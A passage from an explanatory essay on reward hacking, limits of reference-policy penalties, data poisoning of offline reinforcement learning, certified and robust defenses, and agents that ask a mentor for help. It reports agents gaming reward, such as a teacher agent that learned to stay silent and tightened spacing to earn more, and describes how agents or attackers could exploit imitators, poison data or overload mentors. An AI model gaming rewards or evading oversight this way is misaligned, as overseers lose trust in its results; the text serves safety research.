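The penalty for straying from a reference policy also limits reward hacking, but it discourages unusual behaviour whether or not the scorers agree about it. Its strength matters because, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues show, the loss from a wrong reward grows exponentially as the error grows or the penalty weakens.

Even a strong penalty for diverging from the reference policy can fail if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain answer once in a trillion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of a million. A new policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts gains 1,000 points on average, while its divergence from the reference is only about 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such errors can let a policy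 earn unlimited reward without being any more useful than the reference. The reward models measured in the paper didn't seem to make errors of this kind, and a cap on the reward would rule them out.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that developers might trust the people whose behaviour a model learned from, but the reference policy only imitates those people. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, but the imitation, for lack of evidence, gives pressing it a 1 percent chance. An agent that presses the button 1 percent of the time then receives no penalty, even though the operator would never press it.

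### After something unprecedented

Cohen and colleagues prove that this weakness becomes more serious after an unprecedented event. Their Bayesian imitator considers every computable model of how the trusted people behave and gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions.

For each such model, there is a variant that behaves identically until an event E happens and then pursues as much reward as possible. If describing this switch takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. As with the protective models of Cohen and Hutter's agent, data from before E cannot change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ).

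An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour with a total penalty of about Δ bits, however long it continues. If Δ is 20, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, and the agent's lifetime penalty for it is at most 20 bits. A penalty limit would have to be very tight to rule this out.

Cohen and Hutter's agent acted on its worst plausible model, so a protective model restrained it. The imitator instead averages over its models, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit a model that allows the actions that earn reward. An outsider might loosen the restraint by causing a simple event that the agent has never seen, which is the reverse of staging a precedent.

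Collecting more data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows extraordinarily slowly. But their argument assumes that near-optimal reward-seeking has a short description, and no computer could run their imitator.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and served as the reference policy. The agent was rewarded after each student reply according to how positive the reply sounded. The researchers allowed the agent a total divergence from the reference policy of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

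The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Because empty replies are short, many of them fit into one conversation. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then used very little. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent did only part of this.

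A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The agent probably stayed closer to Mixtral than to the human behaviour Mixtral imitates. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7 percent of the time.

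The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can continue a simple pattern unlike human behavior with little further penalty once it has incurred the penalty for starting it. It doesn't test what happens after an unprecedented event, and the agent's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the proof. It also shows that a small average penalty per word gives little reassurance, because behavior that incurs a one-off penalty can change the whole conversation. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones.

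Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, and another gives each 50 percent, the imitator gives them 50 and 30 percent and asks for help the remaining 20 percent of the time. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues didn't know how to build a practical version.

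### Whether conservative training makes hacking worse

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tying each more strongly than the last to a reference policy. They then trained each copy further on mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward.

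They measured the damage by adding up the gap between the reward and the model's real accuracy, each relative to its starting value, over the periods when the gap was positive.

| Strength of the tie (β) | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues report that the relationship is statistically significant, with p below 0.05, but three conditions can't support this. Three numbers can appear in six orders, so they would appear in this order one time in six even if conservatism made no difference. The paper also gives no error bars, although they recommend at least three repetitions in their protocol.

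The damage figures may not be comparable. The gap was negative most of the time and fell as low as −3 million in the least conservative run. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that accuracy grew more than the reward, relative to where each began, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the reward overstating performance. The −3 million figure may come from dividing by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant. An accuracy that rose from 0 to about 36 percent would produce a gap of that size. The damage measure ignores all negative gaps, so it would not count such an improvement in this run.

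The explanation that Sahoo and colleagues propose also has problems. They argue that stronger ties make a model's answers less varied, which pushes those answers into areas where the reward models are unreliable. But the three models started the second stage with almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, between 0.81 and 0.82. The most conservative model's entropy then rose slightly, and its answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers were.

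The mathematics also contradicts the explanation. The paper's proposition is that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof sketch and the longer derivation both reach the opposite result, which makes more sense because a very weak tie lets a model concentrate on whichever answer scores highest.

The penalty for straying also grew with β in the second stage, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. Because the reward was a plain average, the experiment doesn't show whether pessimistic scoring would have helped.

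In one set of runs, the reward models disagreed somewhat more when training began from more conservative starting points. This pattern is worth testing with more values of β, repeated runs and the same penalty in the second stage. Whatever those tests show, staying close to a reference policy in one stage doesn't guarantee safety in a later stage that uses a different reward, because the later training can still find errors that the earlier caution didn't address.

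## Whether caution can be kept without the weakness

An uncertainty estimate has to fall when somebody supplies evidence, or it wouldn't measure ignorance. No repair can therefore stop whoever supplies a cautious agent's evidence from having some influence over it. But much of the weakness comes from poor measurement. The clerical error that doubled A's records misled the agent only because its estimate counted copies as new evidence, which a better estimate wouldn't do. Repairs can limit how far a given number of records, or a given source, can move the agent, but several of them make the agent easier to steer in some other way.

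### Splitting the data and voting

Filtering out suspicious records may not stop data poisoning, because attackers can use true records, which have nothing suspicious about them, or disguise false ones. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that its attack evades standard statistical filters, but gives no detection rates.

Certified training guarantees that a limited number of changes to the data, of any kind, can't alter the result, and it doesn't need to identify the bad records. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical method for offline reinforcement learning. It divides the recorded runs into parts, for example 50, and trains a separate policy on each part. The policies then vote on every action. A fixed formula assigns each run to a part using only that run's data, so adding or deleting one run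 affects only one part.

Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to continue. An attacker who controls one part can move at most one vote from braking to continuing, which narrows the gap by two. Changing 10 parts could therefore tie the vote at 25 each. If ties go to the current winner, the agent still brakes, and the attacker would have to change at least 11 parts to make it continue. Wu and colleagues instead break ties by a fixed order of actions, so if "continue" comes before "brake" in that order, the guarantee covers only nine changes. Replacing a run counts as two changes because the old run leaves one part and the new one may enter another.

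The certificate can apply to a single action or to the total reward. For the total reward, the method searches through every sequence of events the attacker could cause, which quickly becomes impractical in long tasks. A variant also counts the policies' votes from the last few steps. This helped in Freeway, a video game in which the best action seldom changes from one step to the next, but it often did not help in two other games.

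This repair limits attacks through the data, including attacks that use only true records, because adding a true record also counts as a change. It doesn't help if the data were biased from the start. If a drug company paid for most of the trials before the dataset was assembled, the certificate guarantees only that a few more changes won't alter a choice the company has already shaped. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee blindly when an attacker can change many runs or the training algorithm.

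Splitting also leaves each policy with less data, which matters more for a cautious agent. Suppose 50 copies of the agent that chooses between A, B and C each get two of B's 100 records, and every record shows its action's average reward. B's penalty in each part rises from 0.1 to 0.71, which lowers its score to −0.21. With three records in the same part, C would score −0.13. An attacker could win all 50 votes for C by adding 150 true records, three to each part, but would need 376 to sway the undivided agent. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only about 20 changes here.

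### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the split with random noise. They add noise to every training update, which limits how much a few records can affect the final policy. The technique comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to hide whether any one person's data are in a dataset. One form of the guarantee is

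reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) × (reward without poisoning − bδ)

where b is the highest possible reward, δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε grows with the number of changed records and shrinks as the noise increases. If rewards run from 0 to 100, the clean policy earns 80, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the poisoned policy must still earn at least 48 on average.

The method has separate certificates for attackers who alter single steps after the data is collected and for those who corrupt whole runs during collection. It also works when the environment is random or actions vary continuously, which the voting method can't handle. The table shows results for one learning algorithm. "Changes tolerated" is the average number of changed runs that provably can't alter the agent's action.

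| Game | Training | Reward on clean data | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | Voting | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout | Voting | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | High noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

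When the two methods earned similar rewards, noise did much better than voting in Freeway but only slightly better in Breakout. Both methods reduced the reward by about a sixth or more. With another algorithm, high noise reduced the Breakout reward from 389 to 103.

Liu and colleagues also report that their method guarantees at least half the reward in Freeway with 7.17 percent of the runs poisoned, compared with 0.008 percent for voting. This comparison probably overstates their method's advantage. Their Freeway dataset has 976 runs, and 0.008 percent of that is less than one run, so the figure for voting presumably comes from a much larger dataset.

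### What robust learning can promise

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when an attacker can change a share of a learner's records in any way, the learner cannot avoid losing some reward, however much data it has. If the data cover 100 combinations of situation and action, the rarest one has at most 1 percent of the records. An attacker who can change 0.1 percent of the whole dataset can therefore corrupt at least a tenth of the records for that combination.

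The guaranteed limit on the loss depends on what the data cover. If they cover everything reasonably well, the limit grows in proportion to ε, and the learner needs no uncertainty penalty. If they cover only some policies, the learner needs a penalty, and the limit grows in proportion to √(κε), where κ is the largest ratio of how often a good policy would take an action to how often that action appears in the data. Making a good policy's actions a hundred times rarer in the data therefore makes the limit ten times larger.

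Later results have the same dependence. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation (2023)* gives a bound proportional to the total corruption divided by the number of records, so adding honest data lowers the bound if the total corruption stays fixed. For learning from human preferences, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (2024)* gives bounds that grow roughly in proportion to ε, the fraction of corrupt records, with full coverage, but as the square root or fourth root of ε under weaker conditions. If one record in 10,000 is corrupt, ε is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01 and its fourth root is 0.1, so the bounds differ by these factors, leaving out constants.

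With partial coverage, the learner must also know roughly how much of its data is corrupt. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are about one action and all show a reward of 1, while the other 990 are about a second action that averages 0.5. The data would look the same whether the first action is excellent or it is worthless and an attacker changed all 10 records. A learner that assumes the data are clean must choose the first action, and it gives up an average reward of 0.5 if the records are false. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner that can experiment could try both actions. This part of the weakness therefore comes from learning from a fixed dataset, not from aversion to uncertainty.

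If the designer does know ε, the robust learner adds a penalty that, in small problems, is proportional to the square root of ε divided by the action's share of the records. With ε at 1 percent and all constants set to one, the agent still picks B. The penalty again makes the agent harder to steer with false records but easier to steer with true ones. An attacker would now need 10 false records of the new action D instead of 3, but only 129 extra true records of C instead of 376, because adding records of C also shrinks B's share and so raises B's penalty.

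*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make a chosen policy look best, so it doesn't need to limit the number of false rewards. The agent works out which true rewards could have led such an attacker to produce the rewards it sees, then plans for the worst of them. In a simulated example with four states, the best policy scored 0.34 by the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the attacker's policy −0.42. An attacker who knew about the defence could violate the assumption by making larger changes than necessary.

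### Counting sources instead of records

The drug company's honest trials could swamp the evidence for other drugs because each trial counted in full. A designer could limit how much familiarity any one source can add by applying the earlier formula for panels of judges to records from the same source. With a correlation of 0.05 between their errors, the 376 extra records of C from a single company are worth about 19 independent ones. If the other records are independent, C's score rises only to 0.30, and the agent stays with B. No single source could add more than the equivalent of 20 independent records, so the company would need about 20 sources that appeared to be independent.

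However, this weighting makes the agent learn less from large, honest sources. If all 100 records of B came from one hospital, they would count as about 17, and B's score would fall to 0.26. The agent would then choose A, whose score is still 0.30 if its four records come from different places. An attacker could still set up many sources, as the Pravda network did with its websites, or delete records, which the weighting does not prevent.

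Current language models don't seem to apply such a weighting by themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured a table attributed to a government agency over one from a social-media user. But when the user's table appeared twice under the same username, every model favoured it.

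The researchers also separated repetition from agreement between sources. The table shows how far each change moved the models' average preference away from the government.

| How the social-media claim appeared | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies from two users | 33.9 |
| Two copies from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy attributed to two users | 6.2 |

The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to a second source. A model that weighted text sensibly by its origin would do the opposite. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

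Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. They also told it to consider the credibility of its sources. When a government table competed with a repeated table from no stated source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government. The method also worked for types of source that the model had not seen in this training.

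These tests covered text in a prompt, with multiple-choice answers and no reasoning, so they don't show how to weight sources in training data. Exact copies are also easy to remove, and paraphrases would be a harder test. The models didn't show much caution either. Most of them rarely answered that the question was unanswerable when they had that option, although nothing in the tables settled it. A model that trusts sources by name would still be vulnerable to a false label.

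### Asking a mentor

If an agent can ask for help, what it treats as familiar can depend on a mentor's past choices. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives a series of inputs and must either act or ask a mentor what to do. Any action might cause an irreparable disaster. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever an input is too different from every case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering.

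Repetition has no effect on this measure, because a thousand copies of a case are no closer to a new input than one copy. This makes the agent harder to steer by flooding its data. An attacker also can't make a case familiar without the mentor's answer. But a single bad answer makes everything near it familiar, so the agent is easier to steer by staging one case that the mentor answers badly.

The paper first proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a disaster eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, where the mentor's answer in one region reveals nothing about its answers in the others. The agent can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in most of them.

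Under two assumptions, the agent's added risk of disaster compared with the mentor's tends to zero over time, as does the share of inputs on which it asks for help. The mentor's way of choosing must be simple enough to learn, and an answer that is right for one input must be nearly right for similar inputs. Both the risk and the share fall slowly when inputs have many features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million inputs with one feature are 100,000 requests and an added risk of 1 percent. With ten features, they are about 720,000 requests and 52 percent.

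*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding disaster to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, in worlds where some actions can't be undone. The paper compares this result with two theorems from 2019. Vanessa Kosoy's shows that the agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The one by Maillard and colleagues gives a limit that depends on how bad an irreversible mistake can be. Both theorems require a finite number of situations, but a real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice.

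This kind of agent also has less reason to simplify its surroundings. It follows a rule about when to ask for help, and asking doesn't lower any score it is trying to maximise. If developers later try to save the mentor's time by penalising requests, the incentive to simplify returns.

### A deceived or overloaded mentor

All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they hold even if the mentor does badly. If the mentor approves a payment because of a forged invoice, the agent may approve similar invoices without asking and still do as well as its mentor. The 2024 theorem also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but a person who discovers they were deceived will change their answer. The agent may then need some way to withdraw everything it inferred from the original answer.

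An attacker could also send so many strange inputs that the mentor can't keep up. The theorem's limit on requests includes a term that grows as the spread of the inputs raised to the power of the number of features, so with three features, doubling the spread makes that term eight times larger. The theorem still assumes that the mentor answers every request.

Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a day and normally gets 20. If an attacker adds 400 and the team picks requests at random, it will answer only about five of the genuine ones. For the other 15, the attacker has stopped the agent's work if the agent waits by default, or removed the protection if it goes ahead. Limiting requests per customer would help for the same reason that limiting familiarity per source does, but an attacker with many accounts could evade both limits. None of these theorems covers deception of the mentor or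 overload.

Plaut accepts that asking a supervisor for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents, and argues that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents without at least some supervision. An agent that can't ask for help could quit the task instead. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested this option with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the models' average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The study had no comparison with a general instruction to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain the whole improvement. An attacker who wants to stop the agent's work might also be satisfied if it quits.

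### Freezing the estimate

If designers fix the uncertainty estimate before deployment, nobody can change what counts as familiar by feeding the agent new data. This also protects against some attacks on the measurement. It doesn't correct an estimate that was already wrong, though an audit such as Confidential Guardian might detect the error. An attacker can also still disguise an input so that the fixed estimate rates it as familiar.

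The drawback is that the estimate goes out of date. If new situations replace 5 percent of the ones an agent meets each month, 54 percent of the original situations remain after a year. The agent will treat the new ones as unfamiliar.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. The agent can follow a policy it learned earlier or abstain for a reward of zero. It measures unfamiliarity as the distance from one fixed, well-understood situation, and the policy's reward can change only gradually with that distance. The agent follows the policy within a trusted region around that situation unless it has evidence that doing so is harmful, and it abstains everywhere else. If inputs keep coming from the same distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices tends to zero.

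That guarantee fails if every input is far from the fixed point. Suppose the reward for acting is 1 at that point and can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. At a distance of 50, the reward might still be 1 or might be −4. The agent can't learn which by abstaining, so it must either risk the loss or give up a possible reward forever. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results when all inputs are this unfamiliar. An attacker who can make every input look unfamiliar could therefore keep a frozen agent idle.

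Designers could update the estimate periodically, but each update gives an attacker another chance to influence it. Small changes could also add up, as with the detector that accepted a new baseline every week. Comparing each update with both the original estimate and the previous one would reveal this drift. Somebody would still have to decide which changes were legitimate.

### Comparing with an untouched world

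Even with a frozen estimate, an agent can gain by changing the world. The warehouse robot's penalty would still drop from 0.3 to 0.1 if it shut people out. To remove this incentive, designers could calculate the penalty for the warehouse as it would have been if the robot had left it alone. The penalty would then be 0.3 whether or not the robot blocked the entrances, so blocking them would no longer gain it 4 units of reward. The idea resembles uninfluenceable learning and the penalty on recommenders that shift users' preferences.

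The robot would also gain nothing from harmless improvements, such as repairing a flickering light. If managers closed an aisle to people for good reasons, the robot might keep driving slowly there to allow for pedestrians who no longer came. The longer the robot operated, the less anyone would know how the warehouse would have looked without it.

A company could keep one part of the warehouse free of robots and use it as the baseline. This would keep the baseline current, but people would have to do the work there by hand. The comparison would become misleading if the robots affected that part too, for example by shutting people out of the other aisles so that they crowded into it.
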